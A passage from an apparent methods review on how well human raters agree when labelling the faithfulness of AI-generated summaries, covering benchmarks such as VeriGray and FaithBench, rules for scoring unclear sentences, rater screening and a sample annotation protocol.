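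If the last row of the table is right, ambiguous wording has little to do with low alpha in this kind of material. Nearly all the unclear sentences are unclear because of outside knowledge, and much of that uncertainty comes from the instructions, not the text. The Out-Dependent label also covers two different situations. In the green jacket example, the reader needs outside knowledge to understand what the source says. The earlier sentence dating the Eiffel Tower to 1889 would receive the same label, but a rater using the strict definition of faithfulness should easily reject it.

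The figure of under 1% may be too low, since raters can label a sentence ambiguous only if they notice both readings. In a study by Koupaee and colleagues, linguists examined 770 summary sentences from MeetingBank, a dataset of meeting transcripts, and 131 of them (17%) were ultimately labeled ambiguous. The rate is higher largely because the study defines ambiguity more broadly. Its 16 types include vague wording, loose paraphrase and implied inferences, as when a source says that parents rescued a boy from a pit and the summary says they "jumped in". Only 29% of the ambiguous sentences fell into the group that concerns meaning, which includes double readings along with paraphrase and vagueness, but that is still about 5% of all sentences.

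### How far unclear cases can lower alpha

VeriGray's shares make it possible to estimate how much disagreement unclear sentences could cause among raters who make no mistakes. Take 100 sentences, of which 75 are clearly faithful, 15 clearly unfaithful and 10 unclear. Two raters label all the clear ones correctly and toss a coin for each unclear one. They will disagree on about five sentences, and a fifth of all their labels will be "unfaithful". Ignoring the small-sample correction,

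De = 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

alpha = 1 − 0.05/0.32 = 0.84

Suppose that rater A accepts everything that outside knowledge confirms and rater B accepts none of it. They disagree on all ten unclear sentences, and alpha falls to 1 − 0.10/0.32 = 0.69. Two otherwise perfect raters can therefore fall well below Krippendorff's 0.800 cut-off just by interpreting one instruction in opposite ways.

The effect is larger for better systems. In VeriGray, only 6% of the sentences by OpenAI's GPT-5 were unfaithful, but 16% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous. With those shares, alpha would be 0.67 for the coin-tossers and 0.34 for the raters with opposite rules. As systems make fewer clear errors, more of the disagreement is about sentences that the instructions don't settle.

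This supports the view that low alpha is partly due to the texts, but with the average shares, unclear sentences alone cannot lower alpha below 0.69. An alpha of 0.30 must have another cause too, unless the sample has far fewer clear errors or far more unclear sentences. Ambiguous wording at VeriGray's rate could lower alpha by only about 0.04, even if the raters disagreed about every such sentence.

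### FaithBench's "benign" and "questionable"

An earlier benchmark, *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), took a less formal approach. Its 11 raters, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked unsupported passages in 660 summaries by ten language models. The benchmark used summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so the results don't describe ordinary output. Raters could give a passage one of three main labels.

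- "Unwanted" means a clear hallucination that a reader would not welcome.
- "Benign" means a clear hallucination that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, such as calling the president "Joe Biden" when the source says only "President Biden".
- "Questionable" means that the verdict may depend on whom you ask. One example is a summary that turns a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes into "almost 3 hours".

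Each summary then received the worst label that a rater had given to any passage in it. Alpha was 0.748 when Bao and colleagues considered only the "consistent" and "unwanted" labels, 0.679 when they grouped benign summaries with consistent ones, and 0.58 when they also included "questionable" as a third category. They conclude that borderline cases are highly subjective and that the extra labels are therefore necessary.

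The drop in alpha is weaker evidence than it looks, because raters who cannot tell what "questionable" means would produce the same drop. The alphas also come from a second round, in which raters discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked independently, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on the two new labels is low and that they need better categories.

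*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* criticizes both definitions as too vague to apply consistently. "Benign" depends on whether a reader would find the addition acceptable, and "questionable" requires raters to predict what other people would say. VeriGray's definitions refer only to the document and to outside knowledge, and raters must cite a web page for every sentence they label Out-Dependent, so others can check the label. For example, one FaithBench source describes a Booker Prize shortlist and mentions that it is the prize's 46th year, and a summary dates the shortlist to 2014. FaithBench's raters all accepted the sentence, but VeriGray's raters labeled it Out-Dependent because a reader would have to look up the year.

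### Using the split between raters

Researchers can also collect many ratings of each item and see how they divide. Glockner and colleagues used extensive crowdsourcing for AmbiFC, a 2024 dataset of human-written claims and evidence about them. Raters don't have to recognize that a case is unclear, because the split in their answers reveals it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* presents its own definitions as a more efficient alternative and points out that AmbiFC covers only ambiguous language, not outside knowledge. The Booker example points to a risk for any method based on votes, because raters can agree unanimously on an unclear case if they all happen to know the same fact or overlook the same gap.

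Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, scored automatic detectors partly on how well they predicted disagreement among raters. Five raters judged each of 4,000 machine-written translations, paraphrases and definitions. Detectors received one score for matching the majority label and another for how closely their estimated probability of a hallucination tracked the share of raters who had reported one. Raters were split on 29 to 32% of the items. For one of these, the label depended on whether "cigarette" covers anything people smoke or only tobacco.

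Plank lists other ways to score predictions against a distribution of labels, including cross-entropy. If a share p of raters call a sentence supported and a judge gives that answer a probability of q, the cross-entropy is

−p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q equals p. Suppose three of five raters accept a sentence. A judge that gives it a probability of 0.60 scores 0.67, and one that gives it 0.95 scores 1.23, which is worse. Against the majority label, both judges are simply right. The distribution thus rewards a judge for being unsure where people are divided.

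Five ratings are too few to estimate such a distribution well. If people were evenly divided about a sentence, five raters would still vote 4–1 or 5–0 in 37.5% of cases. Mistakes can also look like real division. Five raters who each mislabel a random 20% of clear items will vote 3–2 on about 26% of them. Mickus and colleagues concede that a larger group might have been less divided. They also reviewed 200 ratings from ten people and could reconstruct a reason for every one. This makes careless clicking less likely, but people can find a reason for many wrong answers. They left out summarization because annotation problems made such tasks too unreliable for their purposes, so their results don't show how well the method would work for summaries.

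### Scoring unclear sentences

If a benchmark has a category for unclear sentences, researchers must decide how to count them in a system's score. This decision makes a large difference to GPT-5's score in VeriGray, where about 78% of its sentences were faithful, 6% unfaithful and 16% unclear, excluding sentences that state no fact.

| Rule for the 16 unclear sentences | GPT-5's faithfulness rate |
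|---|---|
| Count them as faithful | 94% |
| Leave them out | 93% (78 of 84) |
| Give half credit | 86% |
| Count them as unfaithful | 78% |

The rate varies by 16 points although no label has changed. Leaving out unclear sentences treats them as if they would divide in the same proportions as the clear ones, so here it gives almost the same result as counting them all as faithful. Reporting the three shares separately avoids this problem but is less convenient than a single rate. The choice of rule doesn't always affect comparisons. Claude comes out ahead of GPT-5 under all four rules, because only 3% of the sentences by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were unfaithful and no model had a larger unclear share than GPT-5.

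In FaithBench, the rule does change the models' ranking. The table gives the percentage of each model's summaries that contain a hallucination, and its rank among the ten models.

| Model | Unwanted only | Also questionable | Also benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1st) | 52.5% (1st) | 65.6% (joint 2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% (2nd) | 54.1% (2nd) | 62.3% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4th) | 62.3% (5th) | 83.6% (joint 7th) |

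Claude falls from fourth place to joint seventh because it often added background information that was true but not in the source. GPT-3.5 Turbo's move ahead of GPT-4o at the top means less, because the percentages correspond to 61 summaries per model and the gap is only two summaries.

Benchmarks differ in how they count borderline cases. When Bao and colleagues test automatic detectors, they count benign additions as faithful and questionable ones as hallucinations. Chen and colleagues count sentences labeled "supplementary" as faithful and those labeled "not mentioned" as unfaithful, so a system's rate of unfaithful sentences depends partly on where raters draw the line between those two labels.

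*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* scores detectors in two ways. One leaves out the unclear sentences. The other ranks the labels from contradicting to explicitly supported, with the unclear ones in the middle, and measures how often a detector puts a pair of sentences in the wrong order, counting a tie as half an error. The best detector, GPT-5 with access to the web pages that the raters had collected, had an error rate of 31.9%, where 50% is chance. But detectors in this test could give only two verdicts, so ties were unavoidable. Based on the published label shares, a detector that perfectly separated supported sentences from all others would still have an error rate of about 17%.

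Excluding unclear items can also change which detector looks best. Seo and colleagues removed 159 ambiguous items from a collection of 1,749 and corrected 117 labels they considered wrong. MiniCheck, a small model trained to check facts, then fell from second place to fifth. Because they made both changes at once, the ranking doesn't show how much of the fall came from the exclusions. Koupaee and colleagues found that automatic judges agreed better with human labels after they removed the ambiguous sentences. Removing them makes the test cleaner, but people who use these judges will still have to deal with unclear sentences.

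### Mistakes in the middle category

When raters have a category for unclear cases, someone who cannot find the evidence in a long document can choose "questionable" and move on, and the label will look like a judgment about the text. Plank herself calls separating errors from real variation an important open challenge.

One example comes from the same golf report, which says that Camilo Villegas made two of the five holes-in-one that day, and that the five equaled a record from 2002. A summary wrongly says that Villegas tied the record by scoring two, when the record was for five in a day. Yet two of the four FaithBench raters labeled the sentence "questionable" and one labeled it "benign". *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* corrects the label to "fabricated".

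VeriGray's own labels can also be disputed. In another source, Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace". In the summary, Turkey claims that the jet ignored warnings to leave Syrian airspace. All of FaithBench's raters called this an unwanted hallucination, but *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* calls it ambiguous because of the word "its". Turkey is very unlikely to have complained that a jet refused to leave Syria, so the original raters were probably right.

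Raters can also apply the category inconsistently. FaithBench's published examples include a source that mentions *Finding Dory* without saying that it is a film. A summary that calls it a film is labelled "benign" because general knowledge confirms it. Another source, dated February 2020, reports 77,984 confirmed cases across all provinces of China and more than two dozen other countries. A summary that calls them cases of "the disease" is labelled "unwanted" because the source never mentions a disease. Most readers would find it at least as easy to infer that the cases are of a disease as that *Finding Dory* is a film.

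Koupaee and colleagues provide the best measurement of this problem. Their raters were professional linguists with detailed instructions, but they still had low agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous, with a kappa of only about 0.40. Kappa rose to about 0.73 after two experts had reviewed every case and made the final decision, but this doesn't show that new linguists would agree. A benchmark that adds a label for unclear sentences should report agreement on it separately and follow Plank's advice to publish each rater's labels, so that other researchers can check whether most of the "questionable" labels came from one or two people.

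## The view that better annotation tasks can fix low alpha

Many researchers think low alpha mostly comes from badly designed studies. Two raters who must each give a 200-word summary a single score, with one sentence of instructions and no training, can disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with the text. On this view, researchers can remove most of the disagreement by defining faithfulness precisely, dividing texts into smaller items and hiring raters who have shown they can do the task.

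The evaluation of the policy assistant for students in *Unjamming Deferrals* gives this view some initial support. The same three raters scored the assistant's answers for groundedness and correctness. Ordinal alpha was 0.894 for groundedness and 0.687 for correctness. The two tasks also shared 39 of the 43 answers, so most of the gap probably comes from the questions the raters were asked.

### Smaller items

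*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on systems that write summaries of about 150 words or more. Only 44 of these papers had people judge such summaries. Raters judged the whole summary at once in 37 of the 44, and only 12 papers reported rater agreement.

Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of judging the same 120 summaries, with three raters per summary for each method. The summaries covered science fiction stories from the SQuALITY dataset and biomedical articles from PubMed. In the usual method, raters gave each summary one score. In the alternative, the researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, and raters decided whether the source supported each piece, usually a clause. A summary's score was the share of its clauses that had support. The table gives the average standard deviation among the raters of a summary, on a 100-point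 scale.

| Summaries | One score per summary | One label per clause |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

A smaller spread between raters does not guarantee a higher alpha. For numerical scores, alpha is roughly 1 minus the ratio of the variance among raters of the same summary to the variance of all scores. On SQuALITY, the spread between raters shrank by a factor of 2.7, so alpha rose only if the overall spread of the scores shrank by less than that. The factor was 1.6 on PubMed and only 1.3 with copying blocked.

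The overall spread may well have shrunk, because a rater who finds three bad errors in a long summary might give it 30 out of 100, while its clause-based score would be 85 if it has 20 clauses. The spread can be small even when raters agree barely more than they would by chance, as in the Danish encyclopedia study by Hussain and Nielbo, where alpha was 0.01. The mean rating there was 4.78 out of 5. If every deduction was a single point, the standard deviation between raters was about 0.4, or 10 points on a 100-point scale, which is less than the spread of the whole-summary ratings in the table.

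Krishna and colleagues publish no alpha or kappa for the whole-summary ratings, but they have better evidence than the spread. They repeatedly resampled the raters of each summary and recalculated how well the human scores correlated with automatic metrics. On PubMed, the average uncertainty in these correlations was 0.35 with whole-summary ratings and 0.15 with clause labels. Shrinking all the differences between scores by the same proportion does not change a correlation, so bunching alone cannot explain the lower uncertainty. The clause-based scores probably separated better summaries from worse ones more clearly, relative to the noise.

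Smaller items may not explain all of the improvement, because different people gave the two kinds of judgment. For SQuALITY, Krishna and colleagues reused whole-summary ratings from an earlier study, whose raters had also helped create the dataset. For PubMed, they hired three new raters for the whole summaries, so that earlier work on the clauses would not influence the overall scores. The clause raters had all passed a test in spotting errors and could see highlighted passages from the source. Randomly assigning raters from one pool to the two methods would have isolated the effect of item size.

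Some of the gain also comes from averaging. A clause-based score is the average of many yes/no answers, so mistakes on different clauses partly cancel. On SQuALITY, all three raters agreed on 82% of clauses, so any two raters disagreed on about 12% on average. With 20 clauses per summary and independent mistakes, that much disagreement produces a spread of only about 5.5 points between summary scores. This helps anyone who needs a score for each summary, but it does not make the label on any single clause more reliable. Fleiss' kappa for single clauses was 0.74 on SQuALITY and 0.53 on PubMed. By Krippendorff's rule, only the SQuALITY labels would support even tentative conclusions.

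Labeling every clause takes a lot of work. When Krishna and colleagues kept a random half of each rater's clause labels, the scores still ranked the summaries much as the full set did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, but the spread between raters rose by 30 to 40%. A team that wants to compare systems could therefore label half of the clauses in twice as many summaries. This works less well when errors are rare, because a random half will often miss the only error in a summary.

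### Whole-summary labels and single errors

Smaller items can also make labels more correct. Zhang and colleagues found unsupported sentences in summaries that people had labeled faithful. They also tested how raters arrive at such labels, by taking either the minimum or the mean of five language models' verdicts on single sentences. For a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence, the minimum is 0, which follows the strict rule that every sentence needs support, and the mean is 0.67, which gives credit for the two supported sentences.

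One of the three sets of human labels, drawn from several datasets in AggreFact, correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models. The other two sets did so for three of the five. Many raters apparently judged whether a summary was mostly right. If raters label each sentence instead, the researcher can apply the strict rule afterward. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency within sentences, so a sentence label can still hide one bad claim among several good ones.

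But applying the strict rule afterward can undo the gain in reliability. Suppose two raters each wrongly flag a random 3% of supported sentences. They agree on 94% of these sentences, but each will flag at least one sentence in 26% of faithful ten-sentence summaries, and they will disagree about whether 39% of those summaries are faithful. A study that labels sentences and then reports a verdict on each summary should report agreement on both.

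Making items smaller also does not help raters agree on vague claims. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), two people checked language models' output for three levels of unsupported claim, with 200 judgments per level. Cohen's kappa was 0.88 for amounts of money, 0.66 for a level where raters had to match numbers in real financial text, and 0.45 for implicit claims. Many disagreements about implicit claims concerned paraphrases such as "remained stable". Raters can check whether a dollar amount appears in the source, but to judge a paraphrase like this they have to decide how much change still counts as stable.

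### Defined types of error

Researchers can give raters a list of error types so that raters don't have to decide for themselves what counts as an error. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) defined seven types. The examples below use the earlier source, in which a strike closed the Eiffel Tower on Monday and the tower reopened on Wednesday morning.

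| Type of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The event or relation | "A strike damaged the Eiffel Tower." |
| Entity | Who or what was involved | "A strike closed the Louvre." |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | "The tower reopened on Tuesday." |
| Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | "A strike began on Monday. It reopened on Wednesday." |
| Discourse link | Order or cause | "The tower reopened, and then a strike closed it." |
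| Out of article | The source doesn't contain the information | "The Eiffel Tower dates from 1889." |
| Grammar | The sentence makes no sense | "The tower strike have Wednesday." |

Three Mechanical Turk workers independently judged each of 4,942 sentences from 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles. They first decided whether the sentence was factual, meaning consistent with the article, and chose an error type only if it wasn't. They saw each sentence within the full summary, because raters can't recognize a wrong pronoun or a reversed order of events from one sentence alone.

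Fleiss' kappa for the first decision was 0.58. Pagnoni and colleagues also report that 91% of raters agreed with the majority. That figure is high partly because, with three raters and two labels, at least two must agree. It cannot fall below 67%, and raters tossing coins would average 75%. At 91%, the three raters were unanimous on about 73% of sentences.

Raters agreed less about the type of error, with a kappa of 0.39 on sentences that all three considered unfaithful. The list may therefore have helped people notice errors without helping them classify errors consistently. One rater's choice of type is not a reliable way to find out whether a system mostly confuses names or mostly invents facts.

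The most encouraging result is a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 between the majority label and an expert's label on 201 sentences. This is compatible with the kappa of 0.58 between raters, because a majority vote removes many individual mistakes. For example, if the labels were balanced and each rater independently mislabeled 12% of sentences, two raters would have a kappa of 0.58 with each other, but the majority label of three raters would have a kappa of 0.92 with the correct labels.

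Pagnoni and colleagues credit the error types with making the decision more objective, and point out that an earlier study reached a kappa of only 0.65 between three crowd workers and experts. But their study also changed much else. Workers went through a tutorial, had to score above 85% on a qualification test, and continued to face artificial errors during the task. They earned 50% more than the average US minimum wage, plus bonuses for good results. In a pilot, rating whole summaries on a scale produced lower agreement, although the paper gives no figure. The study doesn't show what the list of error types contributed, because no group of workers judged single sentences with the same training but without the list.

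### Meaning first, then support

Raters sometimes disagree about whether a source supports a sentence because they disagree about what the sentence means. Rashkin and colleagues therefore split the task into two questions in their framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A rater first reads the output without the source and decides whether its meaning is clear. If it is, the rater sees the source and judges whether it supports everything in the output.

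Suppose a system writes, "It reopened on Wednesday morning." A rater who has just read a source about the Eiffel Tower will understand "it" as the tower and may accept the sentence, but a rater who sees only the output can't tell what reopened. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source during the first question, which asks about clarity, because raters then judged clarity more strictly. Without that question, one rater might reject the sentence as unclear while another works out the meaning and accepts it.

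Their alphas of 0.69 and 0.76 are fairly high for faithfulness. Again, no comparison group answered only the question about support, and the raters were trained full-time staff. Asking about clarity first can also raise alpha just by removing difficult items. For example, two raters might label 100 outputs, ten of them unclear, with balanced labels. If they disagree on five of the unclear outputs and five of the others, alpha is about 0.80. Without the unclear outputs, it is about 0.89, although the raters' judgments of the other 90 haven't changed. Studies that use this method should report how many outputs they excluded as unclear.

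### Screening raters

A test by Krishna and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that low agreement can come from the raters. They took clauses from summaries and put an error into half of them, for example by adding a negation or swapping a name. Mechanical Turk workers with the site's "Master's" qualification and approval ratings of at least 90% labeled only 62% of the clauses correctly, when guessing would get about 50% right. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience labeled 90% correctly and had a kappa of 0.71. Because the freelancers did well on the same kind of test, the instructions and the size of the items don't explain the crowd workers' poor results.

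In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) tried to find good raters on Mechanical Turk. They started with 200 workers who had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. After a training section, the workers judged three summaries on six qualities, including faithfulness. Sixty-two of them failed a simple check of whether they were reading the text, and only 26 passed with at most one mistake. Those 26 could then do a longer task with 40 summaries, which 12 completed. The search cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12.

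Eight of these workers later scored how much information summaries shared with a reference summary. Their alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for workers who hadn't gone through the selection. The task didn't involve checking summaries against a source document, so the figures don't transfer directly to faithfulness, but the difference is large.

There was no clear evidence that higher agreement made the scores more correct. On a sample of 50 questions, the selected workers' scores had a correlation of 0.03 with expert judgments (95% interval −0.61 to 0.65). This result is no evidence that the workers were right, though the interval is too wide to establish that they were wrong. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the same experts' judgments.

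Researchers can also raise alpha by discarding raters after collecting their ratings. Zhang, Mille and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the competence of the unselected workers from their answers, and kept only those above a threshold. As they raised the threshold, alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.75. At the highest threshold, only 7.6% of the workers remained, and only 18 of the 30 tasks still had any ratings, from an average of 1.2 workers each. An alpha based on so few ratings is very little evidence of how well raters agree on the original task.

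It is safer to select raters on items with known answers, or on evidence that they did the work. One worker in the longer task usually submitted scores sooner than a person could have read the article. Removing that worker raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.45, and the removal did not depend on whether the worker agreed with the others.

### Discussion and revised ratings

Some teams have their raters discuss disagreements and then change their scores, as the experts who rated SummEval did. In Siledar and colleagues' study of product reviews, three master's students with experience in opinion summarization rated the summaries, and their first-round alpha for faithfulness was 0.63. Whenever two of them differed by two or more points on the five-point scale, all three discussed the summary until their scores were within one point of each other. Alpha for faithfulness then rose to 0.86, and the average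 alpha across seven qualities rose from 0.50 to 0.80.

This rule meant the second round was no longer independent, and it also nearly guaranteed a high alpha. If three whole-number scores differ by at most one point, either all three are equal or two are equal and the third is one point away, so the average squared difference between two raters is at most 2/3. If all the scores together have a standard deviation of one point, expected disagreement is 2, and interval alpha must be at least 1 − (2/3)/2 = 0.67. That meets Krippendorff's lower cut-off even if the raters still disagreed about every summary as much as the rule allowed.

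The discussion may still have improved the scores. A rater who overlooked a sentence in one of the eight reviews can correct the mistake when a colleague points it out. But a rater can also give in to a more confident colleague, and alpha rises equally in both cases. Bao and colleagues tried to limit this by encouraging FaithBench's raters to keep their judgments if they were confident in them.

Discussion is more useful for improving the instructions, provided that other people then test them. For *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisors, two people independently labeled a pilot set. The team refined the guidelines after reviewing their disagreements, and repeated the pilot until agreement was stable. In the main round, the weighted kappa between the two raters, before experts settled their disagreements, was 0.75 for the benchmark's logic score and 0.71 for its realism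 score. Two additional people then applied the finished guidelines to 30 conversations and reached 0.90 and 0.78. The sample is small and the task isn't faithfulness, but this is evidence that the instructions work for people who didn't help write them.

### Showing raters the evidence

Raters of long documents spend much of their time searching, so highlighting the relevant passages might help them. Krishna and colleagues tested this with 50 clauses that contained planted errors and 50 that didn't. Raters saw either no highlights, highlights that the researchers had chosen by hand, or highlights from SuperPAL, the best of eight automatic methods.

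| Highlights | Correct labels | Fleiss' kappa | Median seconds per clause | Seconds for each of the first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 | 116 |
| Automatic | 92% | 0.64 | 48 | 85 |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40 | 60 |

Neither kind of highlight improved accuracy or agreement. Both saved time on the first few clauses, but the advantage disappeared as raters got to know the document. In a questionnaire, five raters said the highlights helped mainly when a summary was mostly correct and close to the wording of the source. An unsupported claim may have no relevant passage to highlight, so the rater has to search the whole document before rejecting it. Nearly all the raters thought they had to read the entire source first.

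When raters instead find and record the evidence themselves, other people can check their reasoning. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) suggests that labels with marked passages and reasons could reduce ambiguity and raise agreement, but it did not test this. In its own study, people who settled disagreements between human labels and language models mostly sided with the models, especially when the models gave detailed reasons and pointed to specific passages. The models may have been right, but a human label without reasons is at a disadvantage against a written explanation, so a fair comparison needs reasons from both sides.

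### A careful design with a kappa of 0.46

Chen and colleagues combined several of these remedies in TRIVIA+, a benchmark of answers based on retrieved documents. Eighteen people judged single sentences after two rounds of training with feedback. They were instructed to read the article, mark the supporting or contradicting phrases and choose one of four labels. The guidelines also covered many borderline cases. For example, raters could look up general terms online, but not facts about specific people, dates or events. If an answer called Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar and the article mentioned only his surname, the correct label was "not mentioned".

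For about a third of the data, two people labeled each answer. If they disagreed, two more people labeled it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. Chen and colleagues then used a statistical model to identify and remove several weak raters, and collected three labels for each of the remaining answers. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.46 on the answers with three independent labels.

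The material was unusually difficult. Some of the articles ran to 94,000 characters, and to find more hallucinations, the researchers had chosen answers that shared few words with the reference answers. The training and guidelines may still have helped, but the result shows that a team can follow much of the standard advice and still have labels that fail Krippendorff's rule.

The two-label stage could also accept wrong labels, because no further ratings were collected when two raters agreed. After training, single raters were right about 77% of the time and agreeing pairs were right 89% of the time, so about one in nine of the labels accepted at this stage could be wrong. If raters made mistakes independently, agreeing pairs would be right 92% of the time on a yes/no label, and should be right even more often with four labels to choose from. So the raters probably shared some of their mistakes.

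### A protocol for a groundedness study

Suppose a hospital has an assistant that answers staff questions from its policy documents. The hospital wants to know how many of the assistant's sentences are unsupported, and it needs reference labels to test an LLM judge. The protocol below combines the methods with the best evidence behind them. Its numbers are invented.

1. Write the rules before collecting any ratings. Define support as support by the retrieved passages, and decide how raters should treat common abbreviations, simple arithmetic, words such as "today", and true statements that the passages lack. Give an example for each rule.

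2. Draw 500 answers at random from real use. Split them into sentences, but show each sentence within its answer. If sentences often contain several claims, split them further.

3. Ask whether the sentence is clear while the passages are hidden. Then show the passages and ask whether they support the sentence, contradict it or don't mention it. Have raters copy the phrase they relied on, and let them mark a case as unclear only if they name the rule or word that makes it so.

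4. Test candidates on sentences with known answers, half of them with realistic errors. The test must be long enough. Someone who is right 77% of the time has a 29% chance of getting at least 17 out of 20, but less than a 5% chance of getting at least 85 out of 100.

5. Run a pilot on separate answers, with three raters who work alone. Read every disagreement, revise the rules and repeat the pilot with new answers. Do not reuse the pilot ratings in the main study.

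6. In the main study, have three raters independently label 100 of the 500 answers, which will supply the reference labels. One rater is enough for each of the other 400, because errors on single sentences partly average out in the overall rate. Assign these answers to raters at random. Hide the LLM judge's verdicts, and add 60 planted errors that don't count toward the rate or alpha.

7. Calculate agreement before anyone discusses the labels. Suppose the 100 answers contain 500 sentences. All three raters accept 430 and reject 30, one rater rejects another 25, and two raters reject the last 15. The 40 split sentences produce an observed disagreement of 0.053. Since 145 of the 1,500 labels are rejections, expected disagreement is 0.175, and alpha is 0.70. A second rater would confirm 97% of acceptances but only 72% of rejections. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole answers, because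 sentences from the same answer are related.

8. Report how many planted errors each rater caught. A rater who found 51 of the 60 has a detection rate of 85%, with a 95% interval from about 73% to 93%.

9. Look for the causes of the 40 split votes. Suppose 25 of them turn on whether raters may interpret a medical abbreviation that the passages never explain. If a new rule led everyone to accept those sentences, alpha would rise to about 0.85. The team has to confirm this on new answers, since raters who have discussed the 25 sentences already know what to say about them.

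10. Have someone who did not rate the answers settle the split votes, using the phrases that all three raters copied but not their names. Publish the original labels next to the final ones, and do not calculate alpha from labels that people changed after discussion.

11. Give the finished rules to two new raters and have them label 10% of the 100 answers, or more if errors are rare. If they agree much less with the original raters than those raters agreed with one another, the original team was probably relying on habits that the written rules don't contain.

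## Are disagreements mistakes or unclear cases?

Researchers should hire better raters or average more of them if the disagreements are mistakes. If the cases are unclear, extra ratings will not settle them, and researchers need clearer rules or labels that record the uncertainty. Much of the dispute between the views described so far depends on which explanation is right. Alpha does not distinguish between the two, because it only measures how often and how far ratings differ.

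If two raters judge 100 sentences, use both labels equally often and disagree on ten sentences, alpha is about 0.80. The disagreements might all be mistakes, with every sentence having a clear answer and each rater mislabeling a random 5.3% of them. Or 80 sentences might be clear and labeled correctly by both raters, who toss a coin for the other 20. The majority vote of 21 such raters would almost always be right in the first case, but in the second, the vote on the 20 unclear sentences would still depend on chance.

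### Five causes with different remedies

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides the causes more finely, into five sources of problems. It draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. The examples in the table apply these five sources to faithfulness.

| Source | Definition | Example | Remedy |
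|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater did not follow the instructions | A rater overlooks that a summary has the wrong day | Retrain, give feedback or remove raters |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't determine the answer | Nothing in the instructions covers true additions, such as the Eiffel Tower's date | Improve the instructions or the labels |
| Impossibility | The data don't determine the answer | A sentence has two readings, and the source supports only one | Reprocess the data or remove the item |
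| Subjectivity | The answer depends on the rater's values, beliefs or assumptions | Raters differ on whether "almost 3 hours" is fair for 2 hours 45 minutes | Improve the instructions or the labels |
| Identity | The rater is not the kind of person the study needs | A crowd worker submits a chatbot's answers | Remove raters |

"Ambiguity" here refers only to the instructions. A sentence that can be read two ways, which VeriGray labels ambiguous, counts as "impossibility". The cause of a disagreement can also change when the rules change. If a new rule allows rounding to the nearest half hour, rejecting "almost 3 hours" becomes an error rather than a matter of opinion.

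Misjudging the cause of disagreement can do harm. Harvey and colleagues describe annotation managers who treated all low-agreement items as errors and refused to pay large numbers of raters. This is unfair and does not fix unclear instructions. The scheme does not include estimates of how common each cause is, in faithfulness or any other task. To estimate this, researchers need tests whose results differ by cause.

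### Asking the same rater again

A rater who labels the same sentence differently a week later did not have a settled view of it. Tang and colleagues waited a week before telling their crowd workers about a second round, so the workers had no reason to memorize their answers. In the second round, 43 workers redid 860 annotations. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.92 points on the five-point scale, which is large. If no rating had changed by more than one point, 92% of them would have had to change.

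Ratings of the CNN/DailyMail summaries were mostly 4 or 5, so random answers in the second round would produce a smaller average change than the 1.6 points expected if ratings were spread evenly over the scale. If 70% of ratings are 4 or 5, the average change might be about 1.2 points. The workers were probably more consistent than that, but not by much.

Comparing the workers' changes with the differences between workers would be more useful. Suppose each rating is the rater's stable view of the summary plus an error that is new each time. Let E be the variance of the errors and V the variance of the stable views among raters of the same summary. The average squared difference is then 2E between two ratings by the same person and 2E + 2V between ratings by two people. If these averages were 1.5 and 2.0, three quarters of the disagreement would remain even with all raters sharing the same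 standards.

Tang and colleagues did not publish the figures for this comparison. They report that the three workers rating each summary did not all agree on 88% of CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of XSum summaries, but they do not report how far apart the ratings were. Their retest is direct evidence that crowd workers' faithfulness ratings are unstable, but it does not show how much of the disagreement between workers comes from that instability.

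A retest separates stable differences between raters, such as leniency or a different reading of the rules, from passing ones, but it cannot show who is right. A careful rater who is torn between two readings may choose one this week and the other next week. A rater who always accepts true but unsupported statements will pass any retest despite being wrong about those statements every time.

Few researchers run even this test. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, reported how consistent raters were with themselves. Researchers have not agreed on how long to wait between the two rounds. Raters remember their answers if the interval is too short, but one of the interviewees pointed out that they may come to understand the task differently if it is long.

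### Adding many more raters

Another test is to collect dozens of ratings of the same item and look at how they are distributed. If raters see the same answer but some make mistakes, the ratings should scatter around one value. If the item has two readings, the ratings should form two clusters, and ratings from new raters should fall into the same clusters.

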